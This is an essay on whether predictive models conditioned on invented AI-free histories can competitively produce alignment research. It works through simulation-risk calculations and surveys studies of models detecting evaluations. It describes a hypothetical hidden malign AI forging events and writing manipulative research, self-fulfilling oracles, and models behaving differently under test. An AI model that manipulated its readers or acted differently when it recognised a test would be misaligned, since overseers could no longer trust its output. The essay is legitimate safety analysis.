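# Whether Counterfactual Predictions of AI-Free Human Research Can Be Competitive

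## What is the proposal, and what would make it competitive?

Conditioning predictive models is a proposal for getting AI alignment research from a powerful AI that only makes predictions. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Users describe a world in which people kept working on alignment without advanced AI, and the AI predicts what those people would have written. The users never ask the AI to solve a problem or give it a goal to pursue. They then apply the predicted research in the real world.

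*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) proposed giving a model invented press statements, articles and research papers, followed by the title of a ten-year survey that the model then has to write. The prompt might open with news articles, each with a date and a web address, reporting that an earthquake in 2027 wrecked the factories that make the most advanced computer chips. Later articles might report that by 2029 rebuilding has stalled, computing power costs several times what it did, and the big AI companies have given up training new models. The prompt would end with the title "Overview of Alignment Research, 2027–2037". The ruined factories come from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest treatment of the idea, which also lists a solar flare, a collapse of interest in AI, and a nuclear war that some alignment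 researchers survive.

Even if every safety problem with such a query were solved, the predicted survey would still have to be worth more than what its readers could get by doing the research themselves or having AI agents do it.

### What a prompt can and cannot fix

A *predictive model* is an AI system that outputs the observations it expects next, given the observations so far, and pursues no goal in the world. Language models learn to predict large amounts of text in *pre-training*, the first stage of their training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this text to the view from a camera. Events happen, people write about some of them online, and a company's software collects the pages. To predict the pages well, a model needs some picture of the events behind them. Whether real language models work this way is an open question, which Hubinger and colleagues set aside for most of their argument.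 They list rival hypotheses, ranging from a loose bundle of heuristics to a deceptive agent.

The *conditional* is the set of observations that the model must take as given. In the chip-factory query, these are the dated articles and the title. The model fills in the rest with whatever history makes these observations most probable, which depends on the information it already has. The 2023 paper uses Hubinger as an example. Given an observation of him leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. If the model had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake.

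A user can condition the model only on observations, not on the facts behind them. For example, a prompt can include a photograph of a diamond in a vault, but it cannot make it true that the diamond is there. The invented articles are likewise consistent with a world in which the factories collapsed, but also with a novel, a hoax, a test prompt for a language model, or a forgery by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote an essay on why there is no single solution. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the continuation announced a full solution, but they had no way to tell whether it was the best attempt the model could make. More observations can narrow the possibilities, such as a trustworthy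 date and address on every training document, signed endorsements from known researchers, or evidence that the paper was seen on dates other than April 1, which makes an April Fools' joke less likely.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that might loosen the restriction. Their training data would distinguish "someone claimed x" from x itself, so that a query can be about the fact and not just the report. A user could then, in principle, condition on there being no advanced AI, instead of on newspapers that suggest there is none. So far they have set out requirements for marking the data, but no finished algorithm. They also say that competitive performance depends on assumptions separate from those behind their safety argument.

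### Why the imagined world has no advanced AI

If the imagined world contained advanced AI, the survey's most likely author might be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the likely player was a brilliant human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. The likely author of alignment research would change in the same way as AI improves. An AI author is dangerous if it is hostile and can foresee that people in other worlds will read its text, because it could then write a survey that looks sound but leads them to build something that serves its own ends. Even a predictive model that is not superintelligent could do harm by producing a fair imitation of what such a *hidden malign AI*, one that secretly arranged the events in the prompt, would write. The chance of getting that imitation is the *simulation risk* of a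 query. Hubinger and colleagues point out that unless users can keep AI out of the imagined world, the method is safe only if the future was going to be free of hostile AI anyway, in which case nobody needs it. Including wrecked chip factories in the prompt is one way to keep AI out, but it is imperfect, because the less likely the events in the prompt are, the more plausible a hidden AI becomes as their explanation.

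The other reason is that predictions can make themselves true. If traders act on a model's forecasts, a forecast of a falling market can cause the sell-off that makes it correct. A system that optimizes for accuracy can therefore do well by giving whichever answer makes the world easiest to predict, even though people may not like that world. Removing the model's own output from the imagined world does not solve this problem, because other predictive models there might predict what it would have said, and people might act on their forecasts. Its answer would then still affect events. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI at all, which is stricter than excluding only malign AI.

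*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a way to remove this incentive that doesn't require predicting a world without AI. Two or more predictors forecast the result of each action a decision maker could take, and a zero-sum score rewards each for being more accurate than the others, so none gains by steering the choice towards an easily predicted outcome. The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment. The method also doesn't address the problem of the hidden malign AI.

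### From oracles to AI-free worlds

The proposal descends from work on *oracles*, AI systems that can do nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted an oracle with no reason to manipulate its readers. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a rare erasure event hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits to see how things turn out and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

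R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Answers that people read earn nothing, whatever their effect. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw its answer.

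In a small demonstration, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Forecasts were partly self-fulfilling when investors could see them, since the profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where the forecast was erased, but stayed above zero in rounds where investors saw it. The network had learned to predict profits in a world where investors don't see the forecast, which differs slightly from the real one. Predicting an AI-free world means accepting a much larger difference.

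In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. One entrant suggested having the counterfactual oracle predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over some future period. After an erasure, software would compare the predicted posts with the ones that readers had actually ranked highest. One participant replied that another, hidden AI might have written some of those posts to manipulate people. The entrant suggested predicting a more secure forum instead, such as one internal to a safety team. Another participant feared that a hostile AI decades in the future could send messages back through a chain of overlapping oracles, and concluded that nobody should use oracles with long answers. This participant later accepted that a pause after each erasure would break the chain. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020),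 Armstrong gave the prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai. Armstrong judged that the best suggestions had the oracle report what humans would have achieved if they had done the work. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moved the erasure events from real life into the model world in which the system plans.

Large language models made the idea easier to put into practice. A counterfactual oracle learns only from real erasures, so people must sometimes hide its answer, do the work themselves and wait for the outcome. A pre-trained model has already learned from existing text, and a prompt takes little effort to write. But if the model predicts a survey from a world in which the factories fell, nobody can ever check it against the survey that people there would have written.

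In 2022 several researchers described what one might ask such a model, and Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) went furthest. Its prompt describes a humanity that bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, spends 2% of GDP on alignment, and claims a solution in the year 4000. The prompt ends where the textbook containing the solution would begin. One commenter thought such an odd history was more likely to come from a deceptive AI that had taken over and wanted people in other worlds to simulate it. Another asked why a realistic model would simulate two thousand years at all, since AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for protein structures, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. Jermyn conceded that the approach depended heavily on the model staying accurate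 under arbitrary conditions.

Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credited the strategy to a writer called Janus and explained that a predictor, unlike an agent, ranks outcomes by how likely they are. Asked for a great many paperclips, a predictor would describe someone buying them in a shop, while a powerful agent with the same aim might try to turn everything into paperclips. Jose also warned that before a model could predict an alignment researcher well enough from a plain prompt, AI companies might reach dangerous AI by other routes, such as *reinforcement learning*, later training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Lucassen and Hubinger treated this timing problem as a trade-off, in which a query accepts some simulation risk to reduce *timeout risk*, the chance that dangerous AI arrives before anyone has solved the alignment problem.

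The 2023 paper brought these ideas together and drew mostly friendly reactions, but few people took it up. Hudson (2024), one of its five authors, reported in *The Case for Predictive Models* that even they had mostly moved to other work, and partly blamed the paper's length. Hudson still thought the arguments were as strong as ever. A commenter on that post found the safety plan "extremely dubious", largely because it is hard to know which conditional a prompt really imposes. The commenter argued that if users try prompts until the output looks better, they lose the understanding that was supposed to make prediction safer than ordinary training.

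### Competitive in what sense, and with what?

An *alignment tax* is the extra effort, resources or loss of ability that developers accept to make an AI system safer. Hubinger and colleagues look for this tax by asking whether the finished system can do what rival AI systems can do (*performance competitiveness*) and whether building it takes much more compute, data or effort than building the rivals (*implementation competitiveness*).

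In early 2023, "Conditioning Predictive Models" made a good case that the proposal would be competitive to implement. Pre-training used the vast majority of the computing power that went into a large language model, so developers had already done most of the computation needed for a predictor. The remaining work was to choose conditionals carefully. The paper also identified a clear way for this argument to fail, which is that the further training that makes a model useful might turn it into something other than a predictor. Developers would then have to stop that training or change it substantially, and the proposal would no longer be a variation on what they were already doing.

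Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. A system is cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or run than its competitors, and date-competitive if it is ready sooner than they are, or not much later. Which kind matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which an AI that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain control of the future. In that world, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI workers instead fill the economy over several decades, the date hardly matters, and the outcome depends on cost and performance.

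Implementation competitiveness covers both cost and date. For predicted alignment research, the date matters separately because instructions for aligning an AI are of little use once somebody has built a dangerous one. The sceptical commenter on Hudson's post illustrated this with then-hypothetical models. Suppose that GPT-6, with every available method of getting work out of it, could speed up safety research tenfold, and that a developer who allowed only careful prediction had to wait for GPT-8 to get the same help. The help would come late and from a much more capable, and therefore riskier, model. Hudson agreed that bigger models are riskier but expected companies to build them anyway, in which case somebody should know how to use them safely for prediction.

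The method competes with two alternatives. *Unaided human research* is alignment research done by people in the real world without the help of advanced AI. It carries no simulation risk, but it proceeds at human speed, and the timeout risk accumulates in the meantime. *Agentic AI* means AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. These systems would do the alignment research themselves. The two alternatives set very different standards. A predicted survey could save human researchers years of work and still be worse than what a team of AI agents produces in the same week. A developer who already has capable agents will mostly compare prediction with them, while someone who thinks agents are too dangerous to use will compare it with unaided human research.

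Hubinger and colleagues claim that prediction is competitive up to a limit. They find it very plausible that careful conditioning could bring out any ability up to what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Up to that level, they are optimistic that predictors can match agents, because the people in the prediction can make plans and pursue goals, though they expect a predictor to direct its own reasoning somewhat less efficiently. They give no calculation for the five years, and readers could disagree about how much such a group could do under "perfect conditions".

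Hubinger and colleagues do not think the method works above the ceiling. If no conceivable group of humans could have written the text, its most likely author is an AI, so there is no longer a reason to imagine an AI-free world. A model might well have abilities above that level, but no conditional about human authors would safely *elicit* them, meaning get the model to show them through prompting or further training. Asking a weaker model for more than it can do does not help either, since an implausible request raises the simulation risk and improves nothing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest working down a list of less and less likely conditionals and stopping once the results no longer improve.

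They concede that this is not a method for aligning AI of unlimited ability. They hope that the first language models able to transform the world will have few abilities above the ceiling, and that the research people get from those models will be good enough to align the more capable models that follow.

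## How unlikely can the imagined world be before the model credits an AI with the research?

When a prompt reports that an earthquake wrecked the chip factories, at least two histories could explain the reports. Either the events happened by themselves, or a hidden malign AI arranged them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the balance between the two. In terms of odds, it is

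odds of a hidden AI after the prompt = odds before × P(prompt | hidden AI) / P(prompt | no hidden AI)

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes an extremely capable adversarial AI that can predict what users in other worlds will put in their prompts and make events match with near certainty. The events in the prompt then have a probability of about 1 if such an AI is interfering and x if none is, so the prompt multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x.

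Suppose that, before it receives the prompt, the model gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that a malign AI already exists. These odds are only illustrative, and the last column of the table repeats the calculation for starting odds of 1 to 100.

| Chance of the events without interference | Odds of a hidden AI after the prompt | Simulation risk | Simulation risk if the odds start at 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
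| 1 in 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 91% |

The risk reaches 50% when x equals the starting odds. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor. If the observations are less probable than a malign AI already existing, users should expect that AI's output. Adding more disasters to the prompt can't lower the floor, because wrecked factories only make it less likely that someone will build a dangerous AI later, and an AI that already exists could have forged the reports of the damage.

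The probabilities in this calculation are the model's, and its users may have very different ones. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts international politics so well that it gives nuclear war a far lower probability than its users do. The users would put the war in the prompt, thinking it only moderately unlikely, and get research that the model predicts a hidden AI would write. They could find out the model's probabilities for future events before writing the prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be harder for an imagined version of the present.

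Each added detail makes the imagined world less likely. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 20 chance to an earthquake that wrecks the factories, a 1 in 5 chance to rebuilding having stalled two years later, and a 1 in 10 chance to the big AI companies then giving up on new models. The chance of all three is 1 in 1,000, which puts the simulation risk at 50%. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore advise users to condition on the broadest event that would have the needed effect. A general shortage of chips could come from an earthquake, a war or a trade embargo, so it is more likely than any one of them.

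Lucassen and Hubinger also say that users should never condition on an event whose probability is below the prior odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and an even chance of success otherwise, this limit is 1 in 1,000. They doubt that anyone would need to go near it, and think that doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

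### Risk from the imagined years

Even if no malign AI exists at the start of the imagined history, somebody might build one before the survey's date. If the chance of this is 5% a year, the total chance is about 23% over 5 years and 64% over 20. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that a 10-year simulation might be fine, but that over 1,000 years the imagined world would probably fail at alignment and produce a misaligned AI.

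Wrecking the chip factories lowers the yearly risk, but it also makes the prompt less probable. The next table compares a prompt with no disaster to one with a disaster that has a 1 in 100 chance and cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 1%. Both start from odds of 1 to 1,000, and all the figures are again illustrative.

| Imagined years | Total risk without a disaster | Total risk with wrecked factories |
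|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

For one year of research, the disaster does more harm than good. The benefits start to outweigh the harm between the second and third year. Over 20 years the disaster makes a large difference, though a 26% risk is still very high if a single manipulative survey could be fatal.

These figures assume that the prompt doesn't specify what the research achieves. Suppose it also includes articles from the final year reporting that leading researchers have accepted a solution to the alignment problem. A malign AI built during the imagined years could produce those articles just as well as one that existed from the start. The less likely the solution is, the more these articles therefore multiply both the small risk at the start and the risk from all the imagined years.

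In the world without a disaster, the chance that a malign AI exists after five years is about 23%, which leaves a 77% chance that none does. If human researchers have a 1 in 10 chance of finding a solution in that time, only 7.7% of the total probability goes to worlds in which humans wrote it. The simulation risk is then 23 / (23 + 7.7), or about 75%. The risk is 84% if the solution is requested after one year, when humans might have a 1 in 100 chance of having found it, and 78% after 20 years, when they might have an even chance. More time makes human success more likely, but it also gives somebody more time to build the AI. Hubinger and colleagues write more generally that the further ahead a model predicts, the less unlikely the imagined world has to be before the model shifts towards predicting a deceptive AI.

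This is a good reason to end the prompt with a plain title like "Overview of Alignment Research", which doesn't imply that anybody succeeded. But the model may then predict a survey of ten disappointing years.

### Could the AI guess the prompt?

So far, we have assumed that the hidden AI can predict almost perfectly what users will put in their prompts. In the comments on "Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models", Jermyn pointed out that if the AI has only a probability p of arranging the right events, the odds change by a factor of p/x, which could even be less than 1. Users could therefore write ten equally good conditionals and choose one at random, so that p is at most 1/10. Jermyn suggested that users could pick from a thousand weather patterns, any of which might push politics in the imagined world in a useful direction.

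Lucassen replied with an example in which four events can't happen together and each has a 1 in 8 chance. If users pick one at random, the AI guesses correctly one time in four, so the odds of a hidden AI rise by a factor of (1/4)/(1/8) = 2. If users instead wrote a prompt specifying only that one of the four events had happened, that prompt would have a 1 in 2 chance and would also double the odds. Picking at random is therefore no better than asking for something less specific. The same holds for any number n of such events with probability x each, because (1/n)/x = 1/(nx), and nx is the chance that one of them happens. If the events can happen together, the AI might arrange all of them instead of guessing.

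Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should choose the least specific conditional that achieves their goal. Lucassen still wanted a rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, in case more complicated situations offered some gain. The argument also explains why a long prompt can still work. The exact wording of an invented article is extremely improbable, but a hidden AI would have to guess most of it too, so the wording has little effect on the odds that an AI wrote it. Those odds depend mainly on the probability of the broad set of events that would have served the users' purpose.

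Hubinger and colleagues considered having people commit in advance to ignoring a predictor's output whenever a truly random device, such as a quantum number generator, produces a certain number. Users would then condition on that number having come up. A hidden AI could not make the number more likely, so conditioning on it should not change the odds that such an AI exists. However, a prompt can only contain a report of the number, and an AI could have faked the report or tampered with the device. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the conditional to raise the odds of a hidden AI in practice.

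### Explanations that involve no hidden AI

A model that receives surprisingly good research might infer that the field is further along in the imagined world, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 200 chance to worlds in which alignment research started decades earlier, and excellent papers are nearly certain in those worlds. Then x can't fall much below 1 in 200, however surprising the papers would be in the real world. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the simulation risk stays below about 17%.

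This explanation works only if the prompt allows it. Real names and recent dates in the prompt tie the imagined history to the real one, in which the field is not decades ahead. The model's training data also contains a lot of evidence about how far alignment research has actually progressed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering out data that contradicts the conditional, but the model might then learn to predict the filter's output instead of a different world.

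The model may also identify the articles as an invented prompt. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 100 for this explanation and 1 to 1,000 for a hidden AI, and that either would account for the articles perfectly. If the events themselves have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the model assigns about 83% to an invented prompt, 8% to a hidden AI and 8% to the events having really happened. Suspecting an invented prompt therefore lowers the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI, which reduces the danger but may also make the answer less useful.

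If the model only predicts what usually follows invented documents like these, it might write what a person would add to make the prompt longer. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this problem is specific to safety, because such a model would be nearly useless for anything, so AI companies have to fix it anyway. They hope for a model that recognises an invented prompt and still predicts what would follow if the documents were real. They find this plausible but are quite uncertain.

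They are more pessimistic about disguising the prompt, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding them can be extremely hard. Genuine documents may contain many features of this sort that a forger can't supply. Having another AI write the articles adds a different risk, that the model will recognise the AI's writing and predict more of it.

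Early models were erratic at spotting invented articles. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, to judge whether newspaper excerpts were real. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July.

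More recent studies measure a related ability, telling tests from ordinary use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the comparison each scored highest among their company's models. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on agentic tasks. The clues included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer, and unusual formality, according to Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*.

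A model's internal activity may differ between test prompts and real ones even when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer.

None of these experiments used invented news from another world, so they don't show how often a chip-factory prompt would fool a current model. Li and colleagues also asked their question directly, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The trend is still a problem for the proposal, because predicting excellent research takes a very capable model, and more capable models are generally better at recognising artificial situations. They respond partly to style. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in ratings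 of real exchanges depended on which AI had produced them, though ideally none would have. A model could similarly recognise an AI-written newspaper article by its style, even if every event in it were plausible.

### How close are humans already?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that mimicking human researchers helps mainly when humans are already close to a solution. Wentworth measured the distance in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity aligning advanced AI and surviving, conditioning on success takes 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20. If the odds of a hidden AI start at 1 to 1,000, conditioning on a 5-bit outcome raises the probability of a hidden AI to about 3%, and a 10-bit outcome raises it to about 50%. With a 20-bit outcome, a hidden AI becomes about a thousand times as likely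 as a history without one.

Wentworth thought that such a small chance would cause trouble even if users could rule out an AI takeover directly inside the model. Most of the remaining futures would be very strange, with an asteroid or a nuclear war having stopped AI, and few would have researchers working undisturbed for decades. The model must also extrapolate, because research that nobody has done differs from everything in the training data. A model that extrapolates poorly will repeat old ideas, while one that extrapolates very well may correctly predict that an AI takes over and writes the papers. Nobody knows how wide the range of ability between these two failures is.

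Even so, Wentworth considered this the best of the simple alignment ideas. If a powerful model were about to arrive and nobody could delay it, Wentworth would ask it for alignment research from the near future, and read the results before asking for research from further ahead.

Lucassen and Hubinger give a reason to think that the imagined world's improbability, measured in bits, may be lower than humanity's chance of survival suggests. The people in that world have to write down a solution but don't have to put it into practice. A plan that produced the right theory but ruined any hope of using it would be excellent in a prediction, even though it would be terrible in reality. The imagined researchers might therefore succeed in many worlds that are doomed for other reasons, such as a company ignoring their advice. This doesn't help if the theory is far beyond them, the case that worried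 Wentworth most.

### Who writes the breakthroughs now?

When AI systems do much of the best work in a field, good work is evidence of an AI author even if nobody is hiding an AI. The calculations above leave out this effect because they treat a hidden AI as a rare explanation that only improbable events make plausible. Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of the effect in 2022. Given the heading "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article. When the prompt then added "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer". OpenAI had trained this model further after pre-training, which may partly explain the answer.

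In 2023, chess was their example of a field in which an exceptional performance suggested a machine was involved. Mathematics has since become another. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems by December 2026. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of these problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

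*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on a single day in October. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, but withdrew three of the proofs within days. The reported proofs covered 90 of the problems that AI systems rank as the top 500 in mathematics. Most were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples. A sudden flood of deep theoretical papers, which is roughly what a user of the method hopes to see, now looks like the work of an AI.

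Suppose an AI wrote nine out of ten of the breakthrough papers dated late 2026. A prompt that asks for such a paper then starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an AI author. To lower those odds to 1 to 1,000, the rest of the prompt would have to be 9,000 times as likely if humans wrote the paper as if an AI did. Most of the AIs behind these papers presumably aren't hostile, so 9 to 1 is not the simulation risk. But Hubinger and colleagues want no powerful AI of any kind in the imagined world, and by that standard the query fails even without a hidden AI.

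Alignment research may not have changed as much as mathematics. A computer can check a proof, whereas many proposals for aligning AI have no comparable test, and AI's success in mathematics doesn't establish that it wrote the best alignment papers. Still, training on text from 2026 will give a model many examples of AI producing sudden advances in a technical subject, as well as evidence that companies use powerful systems they haven't released. Hubinger and colleagues warned that uncertainty about what other AI companies had built could by itself make the starting odds of a hidden AI quite high. If those odds are 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 1,000, an event with a 1 in 100 chance is enough to raise the simulation risk to 50%.

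Hubinger and colleagues offer a fallback for users who can't be sure of getting a human author. The prompt can report that every major laboratory has agreed to build AI only by some relatively safe method, so that any AI author is more likely to be aligned. Users would need a good idea of what such a method is, and adding this report makes the prompt less probable. If the model is confident that the method would fail, news that it worked is further evidence of manipulation.

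Recent progress also makes the 2027 earthquake a weaker explanation for a world without advanced AI. Destroying the factories would limit the supply of new chips, but the data centres would keep running and the companies would still have the models they had already trained. The prompt must now also explain why people stopped using those models, which makes the imagined world even less likely. Otherwise the imagined history has to diverge from the real one before such models existed, ideally with a predictor trained on text from that time.

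## When is a prediction a better bet than doing the research ourselves?

Suppose researchers have a plan to solve the alignment problem, such as putting the field's best people to work on one approach for five years. They can carry out the plan, or they can give a predictive model reports that the plan worked, ask for the resulting paper, and use that. Predicting seems to remove the chance that the plan fails, but it adds simulation risk, because news of an unlikely success also raises the odds of a hidden malign AI.

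*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares the two options using two probabilities. The first, c, is the chance that the plan succeeds when people carry it out. The second, n, is the probability the model gives, before it is given any news of success, to the imagined world containing no hidden malign AI.

The reports of success then have two explanations. One is that there is no hidden AI and the plan worked, which has probability nc. The other is that there is a hidden AI, which has probability 1 − n, and Lucassen and Hubinger assume that it would fake the reports with near certainty. The chance that humans wrote the paper is the first probability divided by the total:

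chance of success by predicting = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

chance of success by carrying out the plan = c

This treats every paper by humans as a success and every paper by a hidden AI as fatal. For a plan with a 1 in 10 chance of working, the results are:

| n | Success by predicting | Success by carrying out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 10% |

Predicting is the better bet when n is greater than 1/(2 − c), which is about 0.53 for this plan. In other words, the odds of a hidden AI, (1 − n)/n, must be lower than the chance that the plan fails. The threshold for n is just above 0.5 for a plan with a 1 in 100 chance of success and about 0.91 for a plan with a 90% chance, so carrying out a very good plan is usually the better bet.

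In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger guessed that n was high and the available plans were poor, which favours predicting. They allowed that predicting could be the worse bet if somebody thinks of a really good plan, or if the model needs training data so recent that n falls below 0.5. They also argued that users can assume the real world has no hidden malign AI, since otherwise they have already lost whatever they do. If the real world has none, a model trained on a lot of information about it should assign a low probability to such an AI in a very similar imagined world.

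When a plan is very unlikely to work, predicting can be a better bet and still almost always fail. If n is 0.99 and the plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, predicting is almost 100 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails 99% of the time. Researchers whose plan fails may also have time to try another, whereas under the model's assumptions nobody recovers from reading a manipulative paper. It is therefore fairer to compare predicting with everything the group could still try. If its other plans would bring the total chance of success to 50%, the 47% in the table is too low.

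### Predicting only the hard part

Many plans have an easy part and a hard part, and it seems natural to do the easy part oneself and leave the hard part to the model. Lucassen and Hubinger tested this idea on a plan with two independent steps, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. With n at 0.9, their formulas give:

| Easy step | Hard step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
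| Predict | Predict, in the same prompt | 45% |
| Carry out | Predict | 43% |
| Predict | Predict, in a separate prompt | 42% |
| Carry out | Carry out | 9% |
| Predict | Carry out | 9% |

In this model, using one prompt for both steps is always better than predicting one and carrying out the other, whatever the values of n and the two chances. If the group carries out the easy step, it has a 10% chance of really failing, while adding that step to the prompt makes the prompt only slightly less probable.

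Two separate prompts can do better than a single prompt if both steps are hard. If each step has a 10% chance, separate prompts succeed 22% of the time and a single prompt only 8%, because success at both steps is so unlikely that it would be strong evidence of a hidden AI. However, each separate prompt also gives a hidden AI another opportunity. Comparing the formulas shows that separate prompts are better only when n is greater than 1/(2 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the chances of the two steps. In the original example, x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, so n would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

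The single prompt is slightly better only if one failed step ruins the whole plan. Suppose instead that the group tries the easy step first and, if that fails, falls back on a prompt for the whole plan. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 47% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 47%, slightly better than predicting everything from the start. So it makes sense for the group to do the easy step itself, provided that failing at it does no lasting damage.

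### Buying time with simulation risk

These formulas suit plans whose chance of success doesn't depend on the date. Alignment research has a deadline, and Lucassen and Hubinger treat simulation risk as something we can take on to help meet it. If there is a 60% chance of running out of time and no simulation risk, the chance of avoiding both dangers is 40%. Cutting the risk of running out of time to 30% while raising simulation risk to 30% increases that chance to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Moving risk from a large danger to a small one helps because a fatal prediction makes no difference in a future where time would have run out anyway.

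Their example assumes that alignment will take 35 years on average and advanced AI will take 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If both follow normal curves, the gap between them averages 10 years, with a standard deviation of about 7, and alignment comes first about 8% of the time. Before subtracting simulation risk, that chance rises to 24% if predicted research saves 5 years, and to 50% if it saves 10. Saving 5 years would be worth a simulation risk of up to 67%, which would reduce the 24% chance back to 8%. For 10 years, the limit is 84%.

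A forecast of 25 years looked reasonable in 2022, but many forecasts are now much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They roughly mean an AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

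Other forecasts are far slower. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, cites an expert panel whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The panel defined this as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's AI results in mathematics.

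Dates for solving alignment are even more speculative. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) offers a gut estimate that the work is about 10% done, in a field growing by roughly 20% a year. If progress keeps pace with total effort, the work would be about 25% done in five years and finished in about 13, around 2039. Forecasters are similarly pessimistic about the near term. In mid-2026, the prediction website Metaculus showed a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*).

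The table below repeats the example with alignment taking an average of 13 years from the end of 2026, and the same standard deviation of 5 years. For simplicity, each row assumes a fixed date for advanced AI. The last column gives the highest simulation risk worth accepting to save 10 years.

| Advanced AI arrives | No years saved | 5 years saved | 10 years saved | Highest acceptable risk for 10 years |
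|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.8% | 8% | 34% | 98% |
| Start of 2030 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 95% |
| End of 2050 | 98.6% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 1.4% |

(More than half of the 0.8% comes from the normal curve's tail, which allows for alignment having been solved already.)

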